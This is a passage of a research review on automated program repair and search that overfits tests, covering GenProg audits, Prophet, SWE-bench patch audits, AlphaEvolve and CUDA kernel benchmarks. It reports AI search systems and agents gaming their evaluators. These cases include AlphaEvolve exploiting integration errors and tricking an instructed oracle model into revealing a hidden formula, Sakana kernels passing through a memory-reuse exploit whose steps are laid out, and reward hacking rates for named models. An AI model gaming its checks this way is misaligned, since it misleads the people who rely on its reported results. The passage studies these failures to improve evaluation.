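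That figure alone doesn't show how much harm the patches did, because a student's program could have failed some of the held-out tests before patching. The change in held-out test results is more informative, and it depended on the quality of the starting program. The more visible tests a program passed at the start, the more likely TrpAutoRepair was to break held-out behaviour instead of fixing it. GenProg tended to do better on better starting programs, but its fitted line stayed below zero, indicating net harm, until the starting program passed 75% of the visible tests, and barely rose above zero after that. Smith and colleagues conclude that both tools fix more than they break in poor programs and are dangerous for good ones. This fits TrpAutoRepair's results better than GenProg's, because GenProg's patches were slightly harmful for poor programs and close to neutral for good ones.

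Patches scored steadily higher on held-out tests as the share of the instructor's tests used in the repair runs rose from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%. The trend was statistically significant, but the number of tests explained only a small part of the variation between patches. GenProg's minimisation step made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that small patches overfit less, at least when the smaller patch comes from trimming a larger one.

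The source of the tests had the largest effect. When the researchers swapped the suites, so that the tools saw the KLEE tests and the instructor's tests were held out, the patches generalised much worse. One student's median function shows how this happened. It already gave the right answer for five of the six possible orderings of three different numbers. It returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg's patch included this line:

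```
if (n2 < n1) return n3;
```

Only one of the six KLEE tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number is the median. The patch therefore passed all six. But it gave wrong answers for the inputs 6, 2, 8 and 8, 6, 2, which the student's version had handled correctly, and it reduced the number of correct orderings from five to four.

With a different random seed, GenProg added `else return n3` to the end of the same function, which made it correct for every input. Both this patch and the earlier harmful one passed all the visible tests. Smith and colleagues call the second patch a reasonable solution but say it keeps the student's equality checks, which they consider incorrect. Those checks return a number whenever it equals one of the others, which is correct because when two of three numbers are equal, that value is the median.

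Smith and colleagues also tried combining patches by running at least three for the same program and returning the most common answer. With the instructor's tests visible, this did no better than single patches, apparently because the patches tended to make the same mistakes. With the KLEE tests visible, it improved TrpAutoRepair's results very slightly.

### The comparison with novice programmers

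The students had worked on the same problem as the tools. They submitted code to an automatic grader, saw how many of the instructor's tests it passed, and tried again. Their final versions also failed some of the held-out tests. The students' results varied more than the tools' but did not differ significantly from either tool's.

Smith and colleagues describe this as overfitting by the students, but the students saw only how many tests they had passed, not the tests themselves. A shortfall on held-out tests can also reflect a lack of skill, as it can in SpecBench. Smith and colleagues also suggest that repair tools already outperform beginners in some settings, but their finding of no significant difference does not support that claim.

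Still, the comparison shows that some shortfall on held-out tests is normal even for people who have read the assignment and are trying to satisfy it. Evaluators therefore need a human baseline before they treat a shortfall as a special failing of automated search.

### Can weak tests explain the results?

The most common defence of the repair tools is that the tests were at fault, and Qi and colleagues partly agree. A test suite can be good enough for human developers, who know what a feature is for and wouldn't delete it to make a test pass, but too weak to guide an automatic search.

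The group reran GenProg with stronger test suites. In the first round, GenProg found 13 new patches for two bugs, all plausible but wrong. The group then added a test for each of those bugs and ran GenProg again, and it found no patches. They summarise this as "Stronger Test Suites Don't Help", which is true if the aim is to get more correct patches. But the stronger tests did stop GenProg from returning wrong ones, and a developer is better off with no patch than with one that reopens a security hole. However, the group wrote these tests after seeing the wrong patches and still needed a second round, while a developer would have to anticipate the exploits.

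The student programs support the defence better, since more tests did lead to better patches. But the KLEE suites exercised every branch of the reference solution and still worked poorly for repair. Covering the code is evidently not enough if a simple wrong rule, such as the one in the median patch, gives the right output on every test input. Weak tests explain why the tools could return wrong patches, but the small number of correct patches GenProg found has more to do with the edits available to it.

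Smith and colleagues recommend that future evaluations withhold some tests from the repair tool, including tests that run the same code as the failing test. If an evaluation withheld only tests of unrelated features, even an incorrect patch would probably pass them.

### Patches as hints for a developer

A second defence, which the MIT group makes for Kali, is that a wrong patch can still help a person find the bug. Kali had only incorrect patches for 24 bugs. Its patch and the developer's fix changed the same line in 13 cases, the same function in another 5, and different functions that depended on each other in 5 more. The remaining patch, for the web server lighttpd, gave the developer no useful information.

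This is good evidence that the patches point to roughly the right place. It doesn't show that they save developers time, because nobody in the study used them to fix a bug. It also favours Kali over the tools it was meant to defend. GenProg's patches were harder to read because they often hid a simple deletion among other edits, and because GenProg worked on code that the C preprocessor had already expanded.

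The student data can't answer the question either, because Smith and colleagues measured how patched programs behaved, not how close the patches were to the faulty lines. A developer also needs little help finding the fault in a program of about 20 lines.

The defence also depends on the developer noticing that the patch is wrong. In an earlier experiment, developers answered maintenance questions about GenProg's patches, and the researchers concluded that developers could maintain these patches as accurately as human ones and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that the patches were incorrect and that there is no sign in the published results that any participant noticed. Smith and colleagues say that people often fail to spot bugs even when told exactly where to look. Presenting a patch as a clue to the bug's location is fairly safe, but presenting it as a repair that passes every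 test encourages the developer to install it.

### The audit's standing in 2025

The audit was possible because the developers of all three tools had put their patches online, along with GenProg's testing code. The MIT group had also wanted to examine PAR, another prominent repair tool, but couldn't obtain its patches despite repeated requests. Weimer commented on a draft of the audit.

Ten years later, the testing conference ISSTA honoured the audit as its most influential paper, and its June 2025 programme included a retrospective talk. In the talk's abstract, Qi and colleagues write that the paper began as a description of a new repair algorithm, intended for a different conference, and that reviewers' comments led them to turn it into a study of plausibility and correctness. They credit the work with "reshaping evaluation norms", and the award suggests that others in the field agree.

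The abstract is less accurate about Kali, which it describes as outperforming advanced systems. Kali outperformed GenProg but only tied with AE on both plausible and correct patches. The abstract also says plausible patches "may offer no real repair value", while the 2015 paper argued that even Kali's wrong patches could help a developer understand a bug.

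## Attempts to filter out patches that only fit the tests, 2016 to 2026

The 2015 audits showed that most patches that passed the tests were wrong, so repair tools needed other information to pick out the correct ones. This is harder when more wrong patches pass for each correct one. Long and Rinard (2016) counted both kinds for two of their own tools, SPR and Prophet, in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*.

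### How many wrong patches pass for each correct one

SPR and Prophet try the same candidates in different orders. Most of their edits involve conditions. They can add a condition to an existing `if`, put a new `if` around a statement, or insert a `return` or `break` that runs only when a condition holds. In the basic version, a new condition checks whether a variable equals (or doesn't equal) a constant, which must be a value the variable held during a failing test.

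The faulty line of the triangle program needs the extra case `a == c`. Under these rules, the only condition that a tool could add with "or" and still pass all six tests is `c == 2`, which wrongly labels sides 3, 4, 2 isosceles. Extending the tools to compare two variables adds two more conditions that pass the tests, the correct `a == c` and the incorrect `c < b`, which mislabels sides 3, 5, 4.

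Long and Rinard measured this on the GenProg benchmark, leaving out the 36 cases that were not bugs. For each of the remaining 69 bugs, they built 16 sets of candidate patches by varying the number of statements the tools could change, from 100 to 2,000, and switching two extensions on or off. They found that at least one set contained a correct patch for 24 of the bugs. For those 24, they ran both tools for up to 12 hours per set and recorded every patch that passed the tests.

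For the other 45 bugs, no set contained a correct patch. Where correct patches existed, there was usually only one per bug and never more than four. Of the 2,564 passing patches Prophet found with the basic set for bugs outside PHP, 7 were correct, or one in 366. Of the 285 it found for PHP, 18 were correct, or one in 16. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, over ten times as many as for any other program in the benchmark.

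Suppose c correct patches and w wrong ones pass the tests, and a tool tries candidates in an order unrelated to correctness. If it stops at the first one that passes, the chance that this patch is correct is

c ÷ (c + w).

With one correct patch and 365 wrong ones, the correct patch makes up about 0.3% of the total. Allowing more kinds of edit usually adds many wrong patches and very few correct ones. In this experiment, the gains on the few bugs that got their first correct patch did not make up for the losses on all the others.

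| | SPR, basic set | SPR, largest set | Prophet, basic set | Prophet, largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a correct patch in the set | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| Of these: first passing patch correct | 11 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Of these: first passing patch wrong | 7 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| Of these: no passing patch in 12 hours | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The largest set took longer to search and contained more wrong patches that could pass the tests before a correct one. Results from an intermediate set show that the extra wrong patches alone were enough to make the results worse. When Long and Rinard extended only the conditions and kept the basic limit of 200 statements, Prophet's set still contained correct patches for the same 19 bugs, and Prophet found a passing patch for all of them in time. But the number of passing patches outside PHP rose from 2,564 to 10,968, and the overall number of bugs for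 which the first passing patch was correct fell from 15 to 11.

### Ranking candidates with a model of human patches

Prophet does better than SPR on the basic set only because it tries the candidates in a better order. SPR orders them using handwritten rules, such as trying changes to existing conditions first. Long and Rinard explain in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code* that Prophet learns its order from patches that human developers wrote for other programs.

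Each candidate consists of an edit m at a location ℓ in the program. Prophet gives it the probability

P(m, ℓ) = (1/Z) × (1 − β)^r(ℓ) × exp(φ·θ) ÷ Σ exp(φ′·θ).

Here r(ℓ) is the location's rank in fault localisation, so the second factor gives more weight to statements ranked as more suspicious. The list φ records which features the candidate has, θ holds a learned weight for each feature, and the sum runs over all candidates. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training chooses the weights that make the human patches as probable as possible.

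The features record what kind of edit the patch makes, what kinds of statement surround it, and what role each value plays in the old and new code. For example, a feature might record that a new condition checks one of the function's parameters. The features leave out variable names because those would not carry over to another program.

One of the PHP bugs shows why the surrounding code matters. PHP's `isset()` function should check whether a value exists without raising an error, but the faulty version could report one for a position past the end of a string. The correct patch puts a condition around the statement that reports the error. A wrong patch inserts a conditional `return` just before that statement, so the function can exit without filling in its result. This patch passes all 6,957 tests because the test that exposed the bug doesn't check the result. Prophet ranks it below the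 correct patch because the learned weights penalise a `return` placed before an assignment in the same block. The weights used for this bug were trained on patches from seven projects other than PHP.

Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 bugs. When Long and Rinard removed the features that describe the roles of values, that number fell to 10, one fewer than SPR's. Most of the benefit therefore came from these features, which capture how a patch uses the program's variables.

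The ranking matters less when the tests are strong. Long and Rinard calculated what would happen if a developer read up to ten passing patches per bug and stopped at the first correct one. Outside PHP, Prophet's order would yield correct patches for 5 bugs after the developer read 45 patches, while a random order would yield them for about 2 bugs after 76. For PHP, Prophet's order would yield correct patches for 11 bugs and a random order for 10.4.

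Ranking patches also can't help when none of them is correct. Prophet's basic set has no correct patch for 50 of the 69 bugs, and a wrong patch may still pass the tests for any of those 50. Prophet has no rule for withholding a patch in that case, so a developer would have to recognise that it is wrong.

### Forbidding suspicious edits

Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, tried the opposite approach. They read the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced and looked for features that the wrong ones shared and the correct ones almost never had. From these they derived seven rules, or anti-patterns, which they added to both tools:

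- do not delete a `return`, an `exit`, an assertion or a call to an error function
- do not delete an `if`, a `switch` or a loop
- do not delete the only statement in a block
- do not delete an assignment to a variable that a following `if` uses
- do not delete the update of a loop's counter
- do not insert a `return` or `goto` except at the end of a block
- do not add a condition that is always true or always false

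The last rule covers patches that disable code by adding a condition that can never be true. Tan and colleagues found such conditions in 39% of SPR's wrong patches. The rule against early returns covers SPR's patch for the `isset()` bug, which inserted a conditional `return` before the error.

On 49 bugs from CoREBench, a collection of errors in common Unix tools, the rules cut SPR's output from 87 passing patches to 54. None of the 87 was correct, so all 33 removed patches were wrong, but the result doesn't show whether the rules would also remove correct patches.

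The GenProg benchmark is a better test of that, although Tan and colleagues had derived the rules from patches for the same benchmark. Counting one patch per bug, SPR produced 13 correct patches with the rules and 12 without them, and 23 wrong patches instead of 25. The AE version of GenProg produced 2 correct patches instead of 3, and 37 wrong ones instead of 39. When a rule excluded a wrong patch, the search usually found another wrong one.

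Tan and colleagues mainly present the rules as a way to give developers better hints, and the evidence for this is stronger. Across both benchmarks, there were 15 bugs where only the restricted GenProg changed the same line as the developers, and one where only the original did. When both versions of a tool found the same patch, the rules sped up GenProg by a factor of 1.4 and SPR by 1.7.

*Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* reports a similar drop for a Java version of GenProg, from 67 passing patches to 29 across 14 bugs. Such a drop is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the passing patches were correct.

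Rules like these target deletion, which is one way a patch can pass the tests without being correct. They do much less to stop patches that fit only the tested values. For example, adding `c == 2` to the triangle program breaks none of the seven rules.

### Generating more tests

When a program's tests are too weak, tools such as EvoSuite can generate thousands more for Java programs. EvoSuite runs the original program on new inputs and records the outputs as the expected ones. This works for genetic improvement, but in repair the original program is wrong on the inputs that matter most, so EvoSuite can record incorrect outputs as expected.

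Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should add two numbers but subtracts when the first is 10. The test generated for the input (5, 5) correctly expects 10, but the test for (10, 8) expects 2 instead of 18. A repair tool that has to pass both tests cannot fix the bug.

Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, proposed two ways around this. The first, MinImpact, is for tools that can list many passing patches. It runs the generated tests on each patch and returns the patch that fails the fewest. A correct patch should fail a few, because some of the tests demand the buggy behaviour, but a patch that breaks a lot of working code should fail more. The second, UnsatGuided, is for tools that turn the tests into logical constraints and solve for a patch. It has four steps:

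1. Run the repair tool with the developers' tests to get a first patch.
2. Generate tests for the files that this patch changes.
3. Add the generated tests one at a time, rerunning the repair tool after each.
4. Keep a test if the tool still finds a patch, and discard it otherwise.

Ideally, a test with a wrong expected output will contradict the developers' tests, so that no patch can satisfy both. Yu and colleagues give the example of a function that should return x + 1 when x is between 1 and 7 and x − 1 for any other whole number. Within that range, the faulty version handles only 1 to 4 correctly. The repair tool can build a new condition from x, whole numbers, `<`, `>` and `&&`.

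| Inputs in the developers' tests | First patch | Generated test | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 7, 10 | `x > 0 && x < 10`, which breaks 8 and 9 | f(8) = 7, right | The tool keeps the test and can find the correct `x < 8` |
| 0, 1, 7, 10 | `x > 0 && x < 10`, which breaks 8 and 9 | f(5) = 4, wrong | The tool discards the test, since any range with 1 and 7 in it includes 5 |
| 0, 1, 6, 8 | `x > 0 && x < 7`, which leaves 7 unfixed | f(7) = 6, wrong | The tool keeps the test, and the bug at 7 becomes a requirement |

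In the first two rows, the first patch introduces a regression, and the generated tests help. In the third, the first patch is an incomplete fix. A correct test for the input 7 would expose it, but EvoSuite cannot generate one. It takes expected outputs only from the faulty program, so it has no test oracle for the inputs that the bug affects.

Yu and colleagues measured how often each case arises by running UnsatGuided with Nopol, a tool that repairs conditions in Java programs, on 224 bugs from the Defects4J collection. For most bugs they repeated the test generation with 30 random seeds. Nopol alone found passing patches for 42 bugs, but only 2 of the patches were correct.

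Yu and colleagues then used the developers' fixed versions to correct the expected outputs and checked the 42 patches for overfitting. They found regressions in 19 and incomplete fixes in 13; 6 patches had both. Another 14 patches passed every generated test, but the researchers read them and found that they were wrong.

UnsatGuided reduced regressions for 16 bugs, eliminating them for 6, and made them worse for 2. It had almost no effect on incomplete fixes, which improved for 2 bugs and got worse for 2. It turned one wrong patch into a correct one, raising the number of correct patches from 2 to 3 out of 42. Nopol's original patch for that bug had added a condition that contradicted the next one, so the code that depended on both could never run.

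As in the example, UnsatGuided often kept wrong tests. EvoSuite generated at least one test with a wrong expected output for 17 of the 42 bugs. UnsatGuided discarded all of these tests for only 4 bugs, and for those the developers' tests had already led Nopol to a first patch that handled the affected inputs correctly. It kept some or all of the wrong tests for the other 13, which were the bugs with visibly incomplete fixes.

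Yu and colleagues blame the missing oracle for the poor results on incomplete fixes, but their data suggest a second cause. For the other 25 bugs, none of the generated tests used an input that exposed the bug, even though EvoSuite typically produced hundreds or thousands of tests per bug. A perfect oracle would not have changed those tests, because their expected outputs were already correct. Repairing these bugs better would also require a generator that looks for inputs similar to the failing one.

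UnsatGuided was also slow because it reruns Nopol for every generated test. Nopol usually found its first patch within a few minutes, but UnsatGuided's average time was an hour or less for 28 of the bugs and more than ten hours for 3.

### Classifying patches after the search

A tool can also leave the search unchanged and filter the finished patches, which again requires some substitute for the missing oracle. Yu and colleagues describe an approach that generates inputs on which the original and patched programs behave differently and asks a person which output is right. Opad runs the patched program on random inputs and rejects the patch if the program crashes or misuses memory. It needs no expected outputs, but it can't detect a program that runs safely and returns the wrong answer.

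Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, used the way a program runs to estimate whether generated tests should pass or fail. If the original program runs on a generated test much as it does on a failing test, they assume that the new test should fail too, and similarly for passing tests. A good patch should change how the program runs on failing tests and mostly preserve how it runs on passing ones. On 139 patches from several Java repair tools, this method rejected 56.3% of the wrong patches and none of the correct ones.

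That is a good result for a classifier that has no access to the right answer. Its practical value depends on how many wrong patches there are to begin with. If it worked equally well on Prophet's 2,564 passing patches for programs other than PHP, about 1,124 would remain, including the same 7 correct ones. The proportion of correct patches would rise from one in 366 to one in 160. Rejecting a correct patch would also be a serious mistake, because most bugs have at most one.

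### Language-model agents that pass SWE-bench

The standard benchmark for repair by language-model agents, SWE-bench, uses reported problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the project's code and has to write a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the developers added or changed with their own fix, along with older tests that should still pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that people screened for quality.

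SWE-bench grades an agent's patch with held-out tests, which the agent doesn't see. GenProg, by contrast, could try thousands of patches against the tests that decided its success. When a wrong patch passes SWE-bench, it is usually because the tests happen to miss the mistake, not because the agent searched for a patch that would pass them.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, checked the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They found that 7.8% failed the developers' full test suite, which the benchmark did not run. They also built PatchDiff, which generates tests that distinguish an agent's patch from the developers' patch, and found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. A difference is not necessarily an error, since an issue report often allows more than one reasonable fix. Manual inspection showed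 that 28.6% of the differing patches were certainly wrong, or about 8% of all the passing patches. They estimate that the two problems together inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for weak tests instead of differences from one reference patch. A language model wrote additional tests for the benchmark's problems, which revealed 36 problems with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing. The corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 40.9% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. The 345 patches came from many different agents attempting the same problems, so the total is better evidence about those 36 problems than about how often any one agent goes wrong.

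*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) applied a higher standard, which was whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which had been merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' passing patches.

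Maintainers also rejected patches for poor code quality, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The result therefore doesn't mean that half the patches were incorrect, but it is still useful to anyone who treats the benchmark score as the share of problems an agent could solve without supervision.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

These three audits start from patches that passed, so they miss correct patches that failed. OpenAI looked for these in an audit of SWE-bench Verified that it published in February 2026. It examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests required implementation details that weren't in the problem report, such as a particular function name. Others checked for behaviour that the report didn't require.

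The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it selected as the most likely to be faulty. Those 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark of 500. The true share could be higher if some of the 362 unaudited problems have similar faults that models happen to get past.

Such tests can also be gamed. If a test requires a name that appears nowhere in the report, a capable agent that has never seen the fix will probably fail, while one that remembers the developers' patch from its training data will pass. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A higher score on these problems may therefore reflect better memory instead of better repair, and adding more tests of the same kind would make that more likely.

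### The conclusions of 2015, applied to agents

The main conclusion of the 2015 audits, that a patch that passes every test may be wrong, still holds. Faults in the evaluator also remain a problem. SWE-bench's failure to run the full test suite was much less serious than a harness that counted crashes as passes, but in both cases the published scores did not measure what readers would have assumed. The case for a human baseline is also stronger, because without the 47 human patches METR would have attributed all the maintainers' rejections to the agents.

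GenProg had a correct patch for only 2 of the 18 bugs for which it really had a passing one. By contrast, Wang and colleagues could show that only a minority of the agents' passing patches were wrong, even with the developers' fixes to compare against. Deletion no longer dominates either, so Kali, which only deletes code, would make a poor baseline for such agents. Nearly half of the behavioural differences Wang and colleagues found came from patches that implemented a similar fix in a slightly different way, and about a quarter came from patches that changed more behaviour than the developers had.

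Language models do better than Prophet, although they can write almost any patch and so have a far larger search space, which by Long and Rinard's reasoning should make them do worse. The reason is that a language model is much more likely to propose a correct patch than a random wrong one, which Prophet's ranking tried to achieve with a few thousand features and a small training set. The ratio c ÷ (c + w) assumes that patches are tried in an order unrelated to their correctness, which is not true of language models.

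But the advantage shrinks if a system generates many candidates and keeps whichever one passes the visible tests. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of being correct and a 4% chance of being wrong but passing. A single attempt will probably fail the tests, so the developer will know it is wrong. After 100 attempts, the system will almost certainly have a patch that passes, but the first one it finds will be wrong four times out of five.

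## Search driven by language models, 2023 to 2026

A language model can also propose the edits in a search loop, where each round builds on the best candidates from earlier ones. Google DeepMind built two such systems, FunSearch in 2023 and its successor AlphaEvolve in 2025. The language model replaces the random edits that GenProg used in 2009, while scoring and selection work much as they did then.

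### How AlphaEvolve searches

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. For each problem, the user writes an evaluator that runs a candidate program and returns a number. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. In each round, it shows some of the better-scoring ones to a language model, along with the user's advice, and asks for changed versions. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for later rounds.

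Unlike GenProg, AlphaEvolve can write code that isn't already in the program, and it can rewrite a whole file of up to hundreds of lines. FunSearch evolved only a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from its model, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. But the freedom to write new code also makes more exploits possible, such as a table of memorised answers, which GenProg couldn't have written unless the program already contained one.

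The language model can also use information in the prompt that isn't in the score. When Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set, it produced mediocre constructions. It immediately found much better ones after they added to the prompt how small a set was possible. Users can therefore express what they want in both the prompt and the evaluator, but only the evaluator determines which programs are kept.

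For most of the problems, the goal was to find a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points, and the evolved program searched for it. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score was the score of the best object it found. One slow call to the language model could thus lead to millions of quick trials. This setup also meant that two nested searches were optimising against the same evaluator, and either could find a loophole.

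Georgiev and colleagues found that scores that change gradually sometimes guide the search better than scores that rarely reward partial progress, such as GenProg's. One problem asks for seven equally thick, infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another. The evaluator measured how far each pair was from touching instead of counting the cylinders that touched, so a near miss scored better than a wide one. Such scores usually depend on approximate arithmetic, and the search can exploit the errors this introduces. The evaluator required every contact to fall inside a cube with sides of length 100 so that the search could not exploit rounding errors with nearly parallel cylinders.

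### Loopholes in mathematical evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. It appeared in the first problem they tried, which was to find a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, the search eventually found a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because the numerical estimates were wrong.

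For example, suppose an evaluator estimates an integral from 0 to 1 by sampling the function at every multiple of 0.01. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else gets an estimate of 1, although its true integral is 0. Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with fixed step sizes. An evaluator can add up the area under such a function without sampling it.

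Another exploit came from a problem about graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. The problem is to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a graph can have, given its share of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to return 100 graphs, each plotted as one point on a chart of triangle share against edge share. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines, and the goal was to minimize the area under them.

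Between certain points, the true curve bulges above the straight line joining them. A graph with half of all possible edges need not contain any triangles, while a graph with two-thirds of them must contain at least 2/9 of all possible triangles, or about 0.222. A straight line between these two points passes through 0.111 at the halfway mark, an edge share of 7/12. But the proven minimum there is about 0.119, so no large graph can reach the line. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulge as possible and got a better score than any valid answer could.

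The repaired evaluator relied on the fact that the true curve never falls as the edge share grows and never rises more than three times as fast as the edge share. In the example, the two endpoints now show only that the minimum at 7/12 is at most 0.222. To get credit for a lower value, a program has to supply a graph that achieves it. With this change, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

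Georgiev and colleagues had made the task harder by not telling the language model what the problem was. The prompt asked only for 100 lists of numbers. Because it didn't explain that the lists stood for graphs or that the straight lines misrepresented them, this is a very clear case of gaming without any intent to deceive.

A third exploit targeted a language model inside the evaluator. AlphaEvolve had to write programs that guess a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. It could spend 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, or 10 units to put a simple question to an "oracle", a language model with access to the function. The oracle had instructions not to reveal the function, but certain phrasings led it to do so. When asked whether the function was periodic, for instance, it might include the formula, 1/(x+6), in its reply. The best programs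 then simply optimised how quickly they could trick the oracle into revealing the function.

This loophole was partly a side effect of guarding against overfitting. To keep programs from specialising in one kind of function, the researchers tested each program on about a hundred. That meant hundreds of calls to the oracle per program, so they could afford only a very cheap model, which was easy to trick. They later restricted the oracle to close the loophole.

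Scoring too few inputs also caused ordinary overfitting. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt specified a method that worked on square grids of any size n, but the evaluator tested only perfect-square values of n. One resulting program was optimal whenever n was a perfect square but inconsistent for other sizes.

In the first two cases, mathematicians had already proved a limit on the true answer, so an impossible score exposed the exploit. An exploit that stayed below the limit would have been harder to notice, and many open problems have no tight limit. For some of these, Georgiev and colleagues used a second, more reliable evaluator. For example, they checked areas computed by a geometry library against dense sampling, and backed up a fast check in approximate arithmetic with a slower one in exact fractions.

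Exact checking is easier here than in program repair. When the goal is a single object, it doesn't matter how the program found it, and a slow but rigorous check at the end is enough. A repaired program has to work on inputs nobody has listed. The tiling problem is closer to program repair because its result was the program itself.

Georgiev and colleagues don't report how many of the 67 problems led to exploits, so their examples can't show how often exploits occurred. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later project that used AlphaEvolve, lists designing "harnesses whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" as one of the mathematician's jobs.

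### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

Speed is harder to score because the evaluator has to check both that the output is correct and that the timing is accurate. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. The system translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming platform. It then used language models and evolutionary search to speed them up. Sakana claimed the resulting kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch.

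People outside the company tested the kernels and could not reproduce the speed-ups. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes a finding that the search had discovered "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana had confirmed this in a statement by 24 February, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). A copy of the statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* adds that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana thanked the reader who had found the problem, apologised, and said it had strengthened the evaluator and was revising its paper and results.

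The statement doesn't explain the memory exploit in detail, but a known weakness of KernelBench, the benchmark of kernel tasks that Sakana used, would fit. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that do nothing and still pass, because of how the evaluator reuses memory. This can happen in four steps:

1. The evaluator runs the PyTorch version and gets the right answer.
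2. It releases the memory that holds the answer without erasing it.
3. The new kernel receives the same memory for its output and writes nothing there.
4. The evaluator reads that memory, finds the right answer, and records a very short running time.

This resembles the PHP crashes that GenProg's evaluator counted as passes, but here doing nothing also improves the speed score. Asking Weimer's question from 2013, whether an empty program could pass the test, would have exposed such a flaw.

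The lab lists two other common exploits. Some candidates call PyTorch's own fast routines instead of containing a new kernel, and others contain a new kernel but never run it. Whether these count as gaming depends on the purpose. A developer who only wants faster code may be happy with a well-chosen library call, but the call doesn't show whether a system can write kernels.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) describes kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, a range that overlaps with the upper part of Sakana's original claim. The paper introduces a stricter benchmark that can also test the backward pass, which is needed for training.

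Hardware limits can expose some false timings, much as proven limits exposed false results for AlphaEvolve. A kernel that adds two 1 GB arrays and writes the result to a third has to move 3 GB of data, which takes at least one millisecond on a processor with a memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB per second. If the timer shows 0.05 milliseconds, the kernel can't have done the work.

Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels remained in use after the correction. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used it as a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, a review started with the fastest kernel that the archive labeled "correct" and rejected it if it gamed the benchmark or used only PyTorch. The review then moved to the next fastest, until it accepted a kernel or ran out of candidates.

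### A hundred steps of optimisation

Weco AI, which builds agents that optimise code, measured how often searches by such agents raise the score without improving anything else. The study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, is an earlier version of SpecBench by the same four researchers. Despite the title, the agents improved other programs, not their own scaffolding.

The researchers used 43 GPU-kernel tasks from KernelBench and 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a benchmark for writing programs that find good solutions to scheduling, packing and similar problems. For each kernel task, the visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the training speed of a complete model that used it. For ALE-Bench, the visible score came from a small set of test cases and the hidden score from the full set.

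They ran three models for 100 steps per task and repeated every run three times. A run counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. This was true of 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs. These figures include runs with self-critique, which are described below. The rates without it were similar:

| Model | Kernel tasks | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
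| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The model with the lowest rate on kernels had the highest on ALE-Bench, so the results aren't evidence that one model is generally more prone to gaming. The ALE-Bench rates are also uncertain because they come from only ten problems.

The kernel figure is good evidence that the visible score misleads, but not all of these runs were gaming in the usual sense. Zhao and colleagues mention exploits such as disabling gradients, which makes a kernel useless for training, and writing code that works only for certain array sizes. But an honest improvement can also disappear in the larger program. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time and the agent makes it twice as fast, training speeds up by a factor of only

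1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.01.

A small measurement error could hide that gain, and the run would then count as reward hacking. The user would be right that the optimisation had achieved little, but the agent would have done what the visible score rewarded.

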